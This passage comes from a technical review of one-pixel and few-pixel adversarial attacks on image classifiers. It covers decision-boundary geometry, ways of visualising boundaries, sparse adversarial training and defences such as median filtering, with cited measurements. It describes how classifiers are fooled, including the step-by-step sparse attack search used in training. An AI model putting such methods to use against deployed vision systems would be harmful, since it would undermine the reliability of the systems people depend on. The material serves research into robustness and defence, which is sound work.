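However, changing only one value leaves no way round an obstacle, such as a bend that makes the margin rise before it reaches zero. The value must also stay between 0 and 1. Shamir and colleagues say their analysis cannot be applied directly to images because the algorithm ignores this limit. They suggest staying within the range by changing more pixels by smaller amounts, but do not resolve the trade-off between the number of pixels and the size of the changes. Their argument makes it plausible that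 a few pixels can control a network's output, but they do not estimate how often changing one pixel can flip the classification of a real photograph.

### Random networks as a baseline

A network with random weights shows how close to a boundary inputs would be without any training. De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018), in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, studied wide ReLU networks that sort strings of $n$ bits into two classes. They proved that for large $n$, the closest string with the other label is on average at least

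$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{2\pi \ln n}}$$

flipped bits away. For 1,024 bits, this is about 4.9. If a coin toss decided the label of every string separately, the average would be 1. Random networks are therefore much less sensitive than an arbitrary rule would be. Flipping bits at random takes longer still, changing the label only after about a third of them have flipped.

The distance also varies by input. It is proportional to the size of the network's output, whose sign determines the label, so strings with an output near zero are close to the boundary. In units of the output's standard deviation, flipping one bit of a 1,024-bit string changes the output by a random amount with a standard deviation of $2/\sqrt{1024} \approx 0.06$. The most harmful of the 1,024 flips changes it by about 0.2. If the outputs follow a bell curve, 16% of them are within 0.2 of zero, so flipping one bit could change the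 label of about 16% of random strings, even though the average distance is nearly five bits.

De Palma and colleagues ran an exhaustive search on shorter strings. It found 38.3% for 100 bits and 29.1% for 150 bits, compared with 38% and 33% from this estimate. The share falls as inputs get longer. One-bit examples can therefore be common among inputs that happen to lie near a boundary, even though the typical input is several bits away from one.

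Convolutional networks with random weights also have adversarial examples nearby. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that a single step along the gradient, with length proportional to $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$, usually flips the label, where $d$ is the number of input values. The theorem covers networks with a fixed number of layers and smooth activation functions, but not ReLU. For a photograph, this length is a constant times the typical pixel value, so it does not grow with image size, and neither does the largest possible change to one pixel. But the step is spread over the whole image, and the proof relies on the largest slope for any single input value shrinking towards zero as images grow.

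### What training does to the distance

De Palma and colleagues also trained 400 networks to tell odd from even handwritten digits, after turning every pixel black or white. They then counted how many pixels had to flip to change the label.

| Input to the trained networks | Average number of pixels to flip |
|---|---|
| Random black and white pixels | about 4.3 |
| Correctly classified test digits | 10.47 |
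| Misclassified test digits | 2.30 |

After training, random images were still as close to the boundary as in an untrained network, while correctly classified digits were more than twice as far away. The exhaustive search on grey digits described earlier fits this pattern. Changing one pixel could flip the classification of 2.16% of the digits on one trained network, whereas the estimate for random strings of the same length, 784 bits, is 18%.

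Training seems to reduce robustness more for photographs than for digits. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks* (De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd, 2020), a follow-up on residual networks, compared trained and random networks by the L1 size of the smallest change that flips the label. Training on CIFAR-10, divided into two groups of five classes, reduced that size to roughly a third. Training on digits made little difference for real digits. Possible reasons are that objects and backgrounds vary more in photographs, and that the CIFAR-10 networks overfitted, with accuracy 16.3 percentage points lower on test images than on training images.

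The follow-up also contains a theorem that covers convolutions, pooling and skip connections. In very wide random networks, with high probability, the L1 distance to the boundary is at least proportional to $\sqrt{n}$, apart from logarithmic factors. A one-pixel change has an L1 size of at most 3, so as $n$ grows it should become too small to change how most images are classified. But the theorem's constants are too weak to guarantee this at CIFAR-10 size. Even for an entirely white image, the theorem covers only changes with an L1 size below 0.43.

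The same experiments support the earlier guess that distances to the boundary are spread fairly evenly. Over most of the range, the share of images within a given L1 distance of the boundary grew in proportion to that distance, for training, test and random images. Real images closest to the boundary were among the exceptions. They were rarer than an even spread would imply because trained networks were usually confident. Since these are the images one pixel is most likely to flip, assuming an even spread would tend to overestimate how many real images one pixel can flip.

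## Why the boundary cannot simply be drawn

Theorems and measurements reduce the decision boundary to a few numbers, such as a distance or a curvature. A picture would make it easier to see how these fit together, but nobody can draw the whole boundary of an image classifier.

The boundary consists of the images that satisfy one equation, $m(x) = 0$. One equation usually defines a curve in a plane and a surface in three-dimensional space. In the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 images, it defines a surface with 3,071 dimensions.

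The boundary's equation can in principle be written out. *The Geometry of Adversarial Perturbations*, an introductory article, points out that a network's outputs are extremely long but ordinary mathematical expressions in the pixel values. Such a formula makes it easy to test which side of the boundary a given image is on, since that takes one run of the network, but it does not help much with listing the images that lie on the boundary.

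Testing a grid of images is impractical too. Even with only two values per input, 0 and 1, the grid has $2^{3072}$ points, a number with 925 digits.

Researchers sometimes have to test a hypothesis about the boundary's shape without a picture of it. In *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, Li, Fan and colleagues examined the idea that adversarial examples lie on uncertain "bridges", which a classifier creates to connect hard images to the rest of their class. They considered such bridges extremely challenging to locate or visualise, so they instead removed the CIFAR-10 training images that ten shallow networks all misclassified and trained a deeper network on the rest. This network resisted adversarial changes better but was slightly less accurate on unaltered images. The result is consistent with the idea of bridges, but other effects of removing hard images could also explain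 it.

Slicing and projection are two common ways to get a flat picture. A slice shows only the points on one plane through the space, while a projection squeezes the whole dataset onto a plane and distorts the data in the process.

### Slices and the choice of axes

To draw a slice through an image $x$, a researcher picks two perpendicular directions $u$ and $v$ of length 1. The point $(a, b)$ in the picture stands for the image $x + au + bv$. The network classifies the image at each point, and the label determines the point's colour. The boundary appears as a curve where two colours meet.

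The choice of directions largely determines how close that curve seems. Suppose the boundary is flat and 0.1 away from the image.

| Axes of the slice | Typical distance to the boundary in the picture |
|---|---|
| The shortest adversarial direction and a random one | 0.1 |
| One value with 7% of the gradient's length and a random direction | 1.4 |
| Two random directions | about 4 |

All three pictures are correct, but the first makes the image look close to another class and the last makes it look safe. According to *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* (Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues, 2022), most earlier pictures of decision boundaries were meant to show the narrow margins in adversarial directions. A plot with one adversarial and one random axis shows these margins well, but its adversarial axis was chosen because an attack had already found the boundary in that direction.

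Freehand sketches can also exaggerate how wrinkled a boundary must be to lie close to most points. *The Geometry of Adversarial Perturbations* draws a vulnerable classifier with very wrinkled, almost fractal boundaries, so that most points are close to one, but warns that such drawings are only coarse aids to intuition. In many dimensions, even a flat boundary can be close. In a two-dimensional drawing, a step of length 1 in a random direction crosses a flat boundary 0.1 away 47% of the time. In 3,072 dimensions, it does so about once in 70 million tries. An image can therefore be very close to the boundary and still keep its label under almost any random change.

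### Planes through three photographs

Somepalli and colleagues wanted slices that pass through realistic images. Three points determine a plane, so they picked three photographs at random and coloured the plane through them. Each point between the photographs is a blend of all three, like a multiple exposure.

The planes were drawn through photographs because planes through images of random noise were almost featureless. One network, DenseNet, labelled practically all such noise "bird". Planes through photographs with shuffled pixels were similarly uniform.

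They also offered a theorem to explain the uniformity. Let $f$ be an output between 0 and 1, such as the probability of one class, and suppose that it changes by at most $L/\sqrt{n}$ per unit of distance, where $n$ is the number of input values. For an image of uniform random noise, the output is then within $t$ of its median value with probability at least

$$1 - \frac{L}{\pi t\sqrt{n}}\, e^{-\pi n t^2/L^2}.$$

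The exponent here follows the paper's appendix. The main text has $2\pi$ in place of $\pi$, which is more than the proof supports.

For $n = 3072$, $L = 5$ and $t = 0.1$, the formula gives more than 99%. But these classifiers are much steeper near photographs. If the probability of the true class falls from 95% to 50% within a distance of 0.1, $L$ must be at least 250, and the formula gives a negative number, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The evidence for uniform behaviour far from photographs therefore comes from the plots.

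The plots had much more structure between photographs. Convolutional networks of different designs had similar boundaries, while those of fully connected networks were more fragmented. In one plane, two patch-based networks, a vision transformer and MLP-Mixer, had an "automobile" region that the convolutional networks lacked.

Somepalli and colleagues measured the similarity between networks by classifying 2,500 points in each of 500 planes and calculating the share of points on which two networks agreed. Two ResNet-18 networks that differed only in their random training conditions agreed on 83.7% of the points. For vision transformers, the figure was 75.1%.

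The ResNet-18 networks classified about 95.3% of test photographs correctly, so any two of them can disagree on at most about 9.4% of those photographs. They disagreed on 16.3% of the points on the planes. The details of a slice therefore depend partly on the training run and may look different after retraining.

The same method can show the effects of bad training data. Somepalli and colleagues gave 20% of the training images wrong labels and trained ResNet-18 networks of different widths. In networks just wide enough to fit most of these labels, the class regions broke up into many small pieces, and the mislabelled images lay very near the boundary. In the standard network, which is several times wider, the regions were smooth again, and the mislabelled images lay well inside the regions of the classes they had been wrongly given.

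A slice can show more separate pieces than exist in the full space. A flat cut through a horseshoe, for example, can produce two separate patches, although the horseshoe is one object. Fawzi and colleagues found paths between images of the same class, which suggests that many separate patches in a slice may connect outside it.

### One pixel in a slice

A random slice is almost useless for finding one-pixel examples. Take the direction that changes only one pixel's red value. The squares of its components along 3,072 perpendicular directions add up to 1, so each is 1/3,072 on average. A random plane covers two directions, and the component in the plane is typically

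$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{3072}} \approx 0.026.$$

If the pixel's red value goes from 0 to 1, the image moves a distance of 1, but its projection onto the plane moves only 0.026. The changed image is 0.9997 away from the plane. Even for the best aligned of the 3,072 input values, the projection typically moves only about 7% as far as the image. A plane contains a one-pixel change only if it contains the exact direction of that change, and a randomly chosen plane practically never does.

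Planes through three unrelated photographs have the same problem, because moving within them changes nearly every pixel. They also cover long distances. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 with a standard deviation of 0.25, the Euclidean distance between two CIFAR-10 photographs is about 20. A 50-by-50 grid over such a plane has steps of around 0.5, which is several times the typical distance from a photograph to the decision boundary of some CIFAR-10 networks.

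A researcher can easily make a slice that contains a one-pixel example by running one axis from the original photograph to the altered one and pointing the other in any direction. The picture shows that the example exists and how far the wrong label extends around it. But it doesn't show how common such examples are, because the researcher had to find one before drawing the picture.

Choosing pixels at random would give a fairer impression. Zhao and colleagues' counts for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 imply that about 1% of pixels in correctly classified photographs are vulnerable. Of a hundred slices, each covering the full range of colours for one random pixel, about one would show a flip, or somewhat more if their search missed some vulnerable pixels.

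### Flattening the data

Projection methods give each image in a collection a position in the plane. Principal component analysis (PCA) uses the two directions in which the images vary most. The newer methods t-SNE and UMAP are designed mainly to keep similar images close together. The result is a scatterplot, in which clusters often correspond to classes.

No method of plotting images in two dimensions can preserve all the distances between them, and one-pixel changes are a particularly bad case. We can make 1,024 new images from a 1,024-pixel photograph by changing the red value of a different pixel in each one by half its range, in whichever direction there is room. Each new image is 0.5 from the original, and any two are 0.71 apart.

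On a flat page, at most four points can lie 0.5 from a centre and at least 0.71 from each other. If all 1,024 altered images are placed on a circle of radius 0.5 around the original, neighbouring points are only 0.003 apart. Keeping neighbours 0.71 apart requires a circle with a radius of about 115, which puts every altered image 230 times as far from the original as it should be.

Flattening data into a map can also distort neighbourhoods. Wang and Telea (2024), in *Fundamental Limitations of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps*, give the example of flattening a hollow sphere with PCA, which puts points from the front and the back in the same place. Images that are neighbours on the map may likewise be far apart in the original space. A one-pixel change that flips a label can cause the opposite problem, because the two images may be so close on the map that their different labels are hard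 to see.

### Colouring the space between the points

A scatterplot shows labels only where there are images. To fill the gaps, a decision map needs an inverse projection, which turns any position in the plane back into an image. First, a projection places the known images in the plane. Then the inverse projection, often a neural network trained on pairs of positions and images, produces an image for every point on the map. The classifier labels each of these images, and the label determines the point's colour.

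A smooth inverse projection can only bend the plane into a curved sheet in image space, so the resulting map shows the classifier's labels only on that sheet. A line between two colours is where the sheet cuts the real boundary.

Wang and Telea first checked this on a problem with only three inputs, where they could draw the real boundary. They applied six types of classifier to three measurements of each of 100 iris flowers from two species. They then made decision maps in three ways: DBM and SDBM, which use trained neural networks for the inverse projection, and DeepView, which adapts UMAP to the classifier. All three produced sheets that cut across the real boundary. The decision tree classifier split one species' region into two pieces, but only DBM's map showed both.

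For data with more dimensions, they estimated how many dimensions each map covers. They took a point and its 120 nearest neighbours and counted how many perpendicular directions were needed to explain 95% of the variation among them, which is 2 for a flat sheet. The table compares the original data with the same data after projection to the plane and back.

| Data | Original | DBM | SDBM | DeepView |
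|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial clusters with 100 inputs | 66.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| Smartphone motion records | 54.0 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 6.9 |
| Handwritten digits | 53.3 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 6.0 |

The figures for the original data are rough. Wang and Telea cite other estimates for the digits, ranging from 13 to 33, and the artificial clusters actually have 100 dimensions. The difference from the maps is still large.

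The maps themselves, with 500 by 500 points, were even flatter. DBM and SDBM had a dimension of exactly 2 almost everywhere. DeepView averaged 2.2, with higher values near the data points, but these also fell to nearly 2 when Wang and Telea enlarged those areas. DeepView's map is still a two-dimensional surface, though it is more crumpled than the others and passes closer to the data.

DeepView stays close to the data, but it is not the best choice for every purpose. Wang, Machado and Telea (2023) compared the same three methods in *Quantitative and Qualitative Comparison of Decision-Map Techniques for Explaining Classification Models* and found that none was consistently better than the others.

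A map of 500 by 500 points contains 250,000 images, whereas a single CIFAR-10 photograph has 17.2 billion one-pixel variants. The map is unlikely to contain any of these variants, because an inverse projection learns to make images that resemble its training data, and two coordinates are too few to specify a changed pixel at one of 1,024 positions. A smooth, unbroken "dog" region on a decision map is therefore no evidence that the images in it would still be classified as dogs after a one-pixel change.

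### Maps with a movable sheet

Newer methods make the inverse projection easier to understand or control. *Inverting Multidimensional Scaling Projections Using Data Point Multilateration* (Blumberg, Wang and colleagues, 2024) deals with multidimensional scaling, a projection that tries to preserve distances. It finds data values for empty places on the map using a geopositioning technique that works out a location from its distances to known points. A later version, *MultiInv* (2025), also computes decision maps. Because the calculation is geometrical, it is easier to interpret than a trained network, but each place on the map still gets only one image.

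*LCIP* (Wang, Dennig and colleagues, 2026) lets the user move the sheet. It trains one network to encode what the projection loses about each image as 16 numbers, $z$. A second network, the decoder, reconstructs the image from $z$ and the image's two map coordinates. A third network is trained to predict the coordinates from $z$, and the first network is penalised when that prediction succeeds, so that $z$ holds mostly information that the map lacks.

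The user then picks a place $p_s$ on the map and a target image. If $\Delta z$ is the difference between the target's 16 numbers and those at $p_s$, the image at any place $p$ becomes

$$\text{Dec}\!\left(p,\; z_p + \alpha\, e^{-\|p - p_s\|^2/2\sigma^2}\, \Delta z\right),$$

where Dec is the decoder. The slider $\alpha$ sets how strongly the sheet is pulled towards the target, and $\sigma$ sets how much of the surrounding sheet moves with it. In one demonstration, the user makes a frowning dog smile by pulling its picture towards one of a smiling face.

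At any one setting of the controls, the map is still a two-dimensional surface. Changing the settings moves it through more of image space, but the decoder receives only 18 numbers, so the images it can produce fill at most 18 dimensions. They are also meant to be plausible. For the animal faces, the system works with the internal codes of StyleGAN2, an image generator that turns them into realistic pictures. This helps in exploring how a classifier treats realistic variations, but such a system is meant to exclude images like a photograph with one wildly wrong pixel.

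### A set small enough to map

None of these methods is needed for one-pixel changes. The permitted images form 1,024 three-dimensional colour cubes, one for each pixel. Where the real boundary crosses a cube, it forms an ordinary surface that a computer can draw without projection.

The earlier example of a mid-grey pixel shows such a drawing for a linear network. The margin at mid-grey is 4, and the slopes for red, green and blue are 3, −4 and 2. Only changes towards pure green can flip the label, and at pure green the margin is −0.5. The boundary is a flat triangle that cuts off this corner of the cube. The piece it cuts off is a pyramid with edges of 1/6, 1/8 and 1/4 along the cube's sides, which makes up 1/1,152 of the cube, or about 0.09% of the colours. Testing the cube's eight corners finds this piece, while trying colours at random would take about 800 trials for an even chance of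 finding it. In a nonlinear network, the piece could have a different shape or lie in the middle of the cube.

Testing more levels per colour channel maps the cubes more completely. The times in the table are based on an assumed speed of 10,000 images classified per second.

| Levels per channel | Colours per pixel | Images for all 1,024 pixels | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 8,192 | 1 second |
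| 4 | 64 | 65,536 | 7 seconds |
| 16 | 4,096 | 4.2 million | 7 minutes |
| 52 | 140,608 | 144 million | 4 hours |
| 256 | 16.8 million | 17.2 billion | 20 days |

The row with 52 levels matches the brute-force check by Alatalo and colleagues, who used the same number of colours on larger tissue images. For most purposes, 16 levels would probably be enough, since they are only 17 steps apart on a scale of 255, though a very small harmful region could still fall between them.

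To fit all the cubes into one picture, a researcher can record the lowest margin found at each pixel and colour a 32-by-32 grid accordingly. Negative values mark vulnerable pixels, and small positive values mark pixels where a change nearly fooled the classifier. Each result stays at its pixel's place in the photograph, so the grid shows whether the vulnerable pixels lie on the object. It doesn't show which colours fool the classifier, but the individual cubes can. Greyscale images don't require this compromise. For an MNIST digit, a chart with a column for each pixel and a row for each grey value can show the label the classifier gives after every possible one-pixel change.

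### Published maps of vulnerable pixels

Published maps usually contain less than this. Wang, Sun and Wang found clusters of vulnerable pixels in two kinds of "adversarial map". A pixel adversarial map records the pixel changes in successful attacks, and a probability adversarial map records the network's confidence in the target class. Both leave out near misses, so a blank position could be a pixel that barely affects the margin or one that almost flips the label. If the attack's search was incomplete, the pixel could even be vulnerable.

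In an experiment with a known boundary between line images, Kügler and colleagues tested every permitted change. Their heatmaps show how often flipping each pixel fooled the networks, averaged over all the images in a set. The patterns were clearer in larger images, but the averages hide differences between images. If flipping one pixel works 2% of the time, the heatmap can't show whether it works on the same images as flipping other pixels does.

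Morshed and colleagues also list activation maps, saliency maps and propagation maps as tools for analysing one-pixel attacks. An activation map shows how strongly units in a layer respond at each position. Comparing activation maps from before and after an attack can help explain how a change takes effect, but neither activation maps nor propagation maps show how close the margin is to zero.

A full one-pixel map would show which cubes the boundary enters and how much of each cube lies beyond it. That is enough to tell whether changing one pixel can flip the label, but it covers only a small part of the boundary. The nearest boundary point normally differs from the photograph in nearly every pixel, so it lies outside all the cubes. Two photographs could both have maps with no vulnerable pixels, even if one is 0.05 from the boundary and the other 0.5.

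Extending the map to changes of several pixels soon becomes impractical. With only the eight extreme colours per pixel, there are 33.5 million ways to change two pixels of a CIFAR-10 photograph, and testing them all at 10,000 images per second would take about an hour. Changing three pixels gives 91 billion combinations, which would take more than three months to test.

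## What happens when the network or its training is changed

The explanations imply different ways to make one-pixel flips rarer. If the flips depend on the distance to the decision boundary, any training that pushes the boundary away from photographs should help. If a few steep slopes cause the flips, training has to flatten those slopes in particular. If the way the layers are connected spreads a pixel's effect until the label flips, retraining a network of the same design should change little.

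### Training against few-pixel attacks

Adversarial training attacks the network while it learns and uses the altered images as training examples. Most adversarial training uses dense changes, which alter every pixel a little. Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, used changes to a limited number of pixels. Their basic method, sAT (sparse adversarial training), looks for weights $\theta$ that solve

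$$\min_\theta \; \text{average over } (x,y) \text{ of } \max_{\|\delta\|_0 \le k} L(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta),$$

where $L$ is the training loss and $k$ the number of pixels that may change. The training program repeats the following steps for each batch of photographs:

1. It selects $k$ pixels of each photograph at random and gives them random colours.
2. It computes the gradient of the loss and moves the colour values in the direction that raises the loss, within the permitted range.
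3. It keeps a score for every pixel, updates the scores with the same gradient and selects the $k$ pixels with the highest scores.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 up to 20 times, stopping early if the network misclassifies the image. If the selection stays the same for ten rounds, it draws new scores at random.
5. It adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered photographs.

A variant, sTRADES, also trains on the unaltered photographs and penalises any difference between the network's predictions for the original and altered versions. Both methods change more pixels in training than are changed in testing. For tests with 20 changed pixels, $k$ was 120 in training.

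The result depends heavily on the quality of the search in steps 2 to 4. Zhong and Liu also trained two networks with an older, weaker few-pixel attack. These networks classified 56% and 61% of test images correctly under that attack, but only 2.4% and 4.5% under stronger ones.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* compares different kinds of training. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the network classifies it correctly and three attacks all fail to change the label. Two follow the gradient and one searches at random. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, with dashes where the comparison gives no figure.

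| Training | 5 pixels | 10 pixels | 20 pixels | 30 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.7% | 0.1% | – | – |
| Dense changes, limited L-infinity size | 44.3% | 23.6% | 6.3% | 0.7% |
| Dense changes, limited L2 size | 59.7% | 31.3% | 4.7% | 0.0% |
| sAT | 72.9% | 59.2% | 35.2% | 19.5% |
| sTRADES | – | – | 61.3% | – |

The two densely trained networks in the table are typical of the nine in the comparison. Across all nine, robust accuracy at 20 pixels ranged from 4.7% to 13.7%.

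Under the linear account and the earlier bell-curve assumption about slopes, changing the five most sensitive pixels could move an image about 0.3 towards the boundary, changing ten could move it 0.5 or 0.6, and changing twenty could move it 1 or slightly more. Training against L2 changes usually aims to make a network withstand changes of length up to 0.5, so it should help a lot against five-pixel changes and very little against twenty-pixel ones. The L2-trained network behaved this way, but the estimate is too rough for the match to be more than weak evidence for the linear account.

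The spread of a pixel's effect through the layers can't be the whole explanation. The ordinary, sAT and sTRADES networks all use the same version of ResNet-18 and differ only in their weights, so a pixel can reach the same units in each.

The results also suggest that nonlinearity does not always make a network easier to fool. First-order predictions were misleading on the two sparsely trained networks, yet these networks were the most robust. Their training may have caused both the misleading predictions and the robustness, because training against a gradient-guided attack can protect a network partly by making its gradients misleading. On the sAT network, each gradient-guided attack alone left at least 75% of images correctly classified, while random search left only 35.2%. Most of the apparent protection against gradient-guided attacks therefore failed against random search, but 35.2%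 is still far above the ordinary network's result.

Robust accuracy can only fall as attacks improve. Adding a newer search from the same comparison to the original three attacks lowered it to 31.9% for sAT and 56.3% for sTRADES. Sparse training also lowers accuracy on unaltered photographs. Zhong and Liu measured 84.5% for sAT and 89.8% for sTRADES, compared with 93.9% for ordinary training.

On ImageNet, dense training helped less. With 20 changed pixels, an ordinary ResNet-50 had a robust accuracy of 17.6%, and two densely trained ones had 16.9% and 19.1%. With 50 changed pixels, the ordinary network had 2.6% and both densely trained ones had 7.6%.

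### From few pixels to one

These results all come from changing a few pixels. The smallest budget in the comparison was three pixels, and the ordinary CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of 20.6% at that budget.

*Adversarial Robustness Assessment* (Kotyan and Vargas, 2019) tested one-pixel and dense attacks on 100 CIFAR-10 images, using an ordinary ResNet and one trained against dense changes. Attacks that could shift every value by one step out of 255, the kind of change the training was meant for, succeeded 33% of the time on the ordinary network and 3% on the trained one. But one-pixel attacks succeeded more often on the trained network, on 22% of images compared with 12% for the ordinary network. The distance account predicts that they should succeed less often on the trained network.

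This measurement is too weak to show that the prediction failed, because with 100 images per network the difference could be chance. The same ordinary ResNet had a one-pixel success rate of 29% on another set of images, and a different search method raised the rate from 12% to 24%. With five pixels, Kotyan and Vargas found success rates of 73% without dense training and 66% with it. Dense training therefore helped much less than in the 2026 comparison, which used stronger attacks.

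The five-pixel results for sparse training set a rough upper limit on one-pixel vulnerability, because an attack that may change five pixels should also flip any image that one pixel can flip. On 1,000 test images, the three attacks and an early version of the newer search together reduced the sAT network's accuracy to 70.5% at five pixels. Its accuracy without an attack is about 84.5%, so changing one pixel should flip at most about 17% of the images it classifies correctly (14 of every 84.5). Zhao and colleagues flipped 28.4% of correctly classified images on an ordinary ResNet18 by changing one pixel. Sparse training therefore probably reduces one-pixel vulnerability, although nobody seems to have measured the one-pixel rate for these networks directly.

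### A prediction that training would not help

In *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples*, Shamir and colleagues wrote that adversarial training "should have no effect on the existence of adversarial examples". They argued that about eleven input values can control a ten-class network, based only on the number of classes and the network being piecewise linear, neither of which training changes. Yet the adversarially trained sTRADES network kept the right label on more than half of the test images when attacks could change 20 pixels, or 60 input values.

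The two results are compatible because Shamir and colleagues let input values grow without limit. Suppose an image has a margin of 4, the network is linear around it, and training has reduced every slope to 0.05 or less. Within the permitted range, each value can move by at most 1, so changing 60 values lowers the margin by at most 3 and the label stays the same. If the values had no limit, moving a single value with a slope of 0.05 by more than 80 would be enough to change the label.

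Robust accuracy also depends on how many pixels the attack is allowed to change. The sAT network's robust accuracy fell from 72.9% at five pixels to 19.5% at thirty, and would presumably approach zero with more. Training raised the number of pixels an attack needs but did not eliminate adversarial examples, and Shamir and colleagues' prediction was about whether such examples exist.

An image that survives these attacks could still have a few-pixel adversarial example that they missed. The verifiers of Shapira and colleagues can determine whether one exists for some images on small networks, but only for changes to at most six pixels. Because six is fewer than eleven, these proofs don't contradict the prediction either.

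### Smoother networks

Smoothing the network should make one-pixel flips less common if bends in its response create them. But the measurements of full pixel changes suggested that bends mostly weaken the effect of steep slopes, in which case smoothing could make flips more common.

Curvature regularisation is the obvious way to find out. It adds a penalty to the training loss, for example

$$\gamma\,\|\nabla L(x + hz) - \nabla L(x)\|^2,$$

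where $z$ is a direction of length 1, $h$ is a small distance and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero if the gradient stays the same between the photograph and the nearby point. It rewards a network for being nearly linear over the distance $h$, but a one-pixel change has a length of around 0.9. A network could be very smooth close to the photograph and still bend sharply before the pixel reaches its new colour.

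There seem to be no published one-pixel or few-pixel tests designed to answer this question. The nearest evidence is in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (Zhong, Huang and Liu, 2025). They tried to reduce the computation needed for sparse training by replacing the 20-step search with a single step. For sAT, robust accuracy at 20 pixels fell from 36.2% to 0.0%. They found three established remedies ineffective or insufficient, including GradAlign, which trains the network so that its gradients at a photograph and at an altered copy point in similar directions.

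This failure is weak evidence about whether smoothness protects a network, because the one-step search was changing the wrong pixels. The network had learned to cope with that search so well that it correctly classified 90.4% of the images the search altered, compared with 77.5% of unaltered images. When Zhong and colleagues moved the altered pixels only part of the way to their new colours, accuracy dipped to 69.1% at a fifth of the way, then rose again as the colours moved further. It stayed far above the 0.0% that stronger attacks reached by choosing other pixels.

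Zhong and colleagues' own remedy smooths the loss as a function of the network's weights rather than its response to a pixel. A tiny change in the weights can make a different pixel the most harmful one, so the loss that training tries to lower changes abruptly. They found that these changes were more abrupt than in dense training, even when they altered only one pixel per image. To smooth the loss, they softened the training labels, mixed the losses on original and altered images, and added random noise. One-step training then reached 63.0% at 20 pixels in 50 minutes, while 20-step sTRADES took five and a half hours to reach 61.7%.

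### Convolutions and patches

In a convolutional network, a pixel's effect spreads outwards gradually through overlapping filters. A vision transformer divides the image into patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and its attention layers can pass information directly between distant patches. Transformers should therefore be much harder to fool if few-pixel flips depend on gradual spreading through filters. If distance and slopes matter most, a convolutional network and a transformer with similar training should be about equally easy to fool.

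The 2026 comparison includes one transformer, XCiT, alongside convolutional networks that were also trained against dense changes of limited L-infinity size.

| Images and pixels changed | XCiT | Convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20 pixels | 8.9% | 5.2–7.6% |
| ImageNet, 20 pixels | 46.1% | 11.4–19.1% |
| ImageNet, 50 pixels | 28.4% | 4.2–7.6% |

On CIFAR-10 the transformer, XCiT, was hardly more robust, so few-pixel attacks don't depend on a purely convolutional design. On ImageNet it was much more robust. The type of layer may explain that difference, but the networks also differ in size, training recipe and accuracy on unaltered images. XCiT also contains some convolutions, so it is a poor test of how a network without them would behave.

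Of the comparisons between networks without adversarial training, the one in *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) has the most closely matched training. There, a transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 with similar image augmentation were about equally easy to fool with dense changes of limited L2 size.

In studies of sparser changes, whether transformers are more robust than convolutional networks depends on the attack. *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) found that attacks on plain transformers had to change pixel values by more than 0.8, while smaller changes to fewer pixels were enough on hybrids with convolutional layers. *Patch-Fool* (2022) also describes transformers as more robust than convolutional networks when only a few pixels change. But when an attack may repaint a whole patch, *Adversarial Token Attacks on Vision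 Transformers* (2021) found that ResNets had up to about 30% higher robust accuracy than transformers. A single pixel is one of 256 in a 16-by-16 patch, so results for whole patches are a poor guide to one-pixel changes.

Few-pixel results can also be misleading. Kotyan and Vargas attacked seven kinds of network by changing increasing numbers of pixels. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded on four of them, again using 100 images.

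| Network | Ordinary accuracy | 1 pixel | 3 pixels | 10 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 94.5% | 9% | 43% | 78% |
| ResNet | 92.7% | 12% | 52% | 85% |
| CapsNet | 79.0% | 21% | 37% | 57% |
| LeNet | 73.6% | 58% | 86% | 99% |

CapsNet, which arranges its units in small groups called capsules, was the hardest of the seven to fool with ten pixels but the second easiest with one. The one-pixel differences among the first three rows are small enough to be partly chance, but CapsNet shows no sign of keeping its ten-pixel advantage when only one pixel is changed. A transformer that withstands 50-pixel attacks on ImageNet may also have no advantage against one-pixel attacks.

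### Filtering the image first

A median filter replaces each value in an image with the middle value of a small window around it, usually 3 by 3 pixels. Suppose eight of the nine values in a window are 40, 40, 41, 41, 42, 42, 43 and 44. The middle value lies between 41 and 42 whatever the ninth value is, so an attacker who turns that pixel black or white will barely change the filtered image. Truncated sums use a similar idea, since they also discard extreme values.

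The filter is less effective at edges. If four of the other eight values are 40 and four are 200, the ninth determines whether the result is 40, 200 or something in between. An attacker who controls five of the nine pixels can set the result to any value.

A median filter removes an isolated dot before the network receives the image, so every explanation of one-pixel flips predicts that the filter will stop most of them. Its success therefore can't help to choose between the explanations. The filter doesn't change the network's own decision boundary, which is still as curved as before and just as close to the filtered photograph. Testing that boundary would require recolouring a pixel after filtering, because recolouring one beforehand mainly tests the filter. The same applies to pixel restoration, another defence that Morshed and colleagues review.

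Shamir and colleagues name median filters as a possible exception to their prediction because such filters are usually not continuous. That reason seems mistaken. The median of a window can't change by more than the largest change to any value in the window, so a median filter is continuous. It is also piecewise linear, like the networks in their theory. It could still make their algorithm fail, because a small change to a pixel has no effect unless that pixel supplies the middle value of some window. The equations that the algorithm solves at each step may then have no solution.

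Other kinds of processing may leave the dot in place. Kotyan and Vargas tested feature squeezing, a family of methods that simplify an image before classification, and one-pixel attacks still succeeded on 17% of the images. If the squeezing only reduces the number of colour levels, a pure white dot stays pure white. They also tested total variance minimisation, which smooths the whole image. The attacks then succeeded on 16% of the images, and accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images fell to 47.55%.

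### Training images with a telltale pixel

Under the linear account, training should give a large weight to a single pixel if it is informative enough. A convolutional network might seem unable to let one pixel decide the class, because it applies the same filters everywhere and usually averages over positions at the end.

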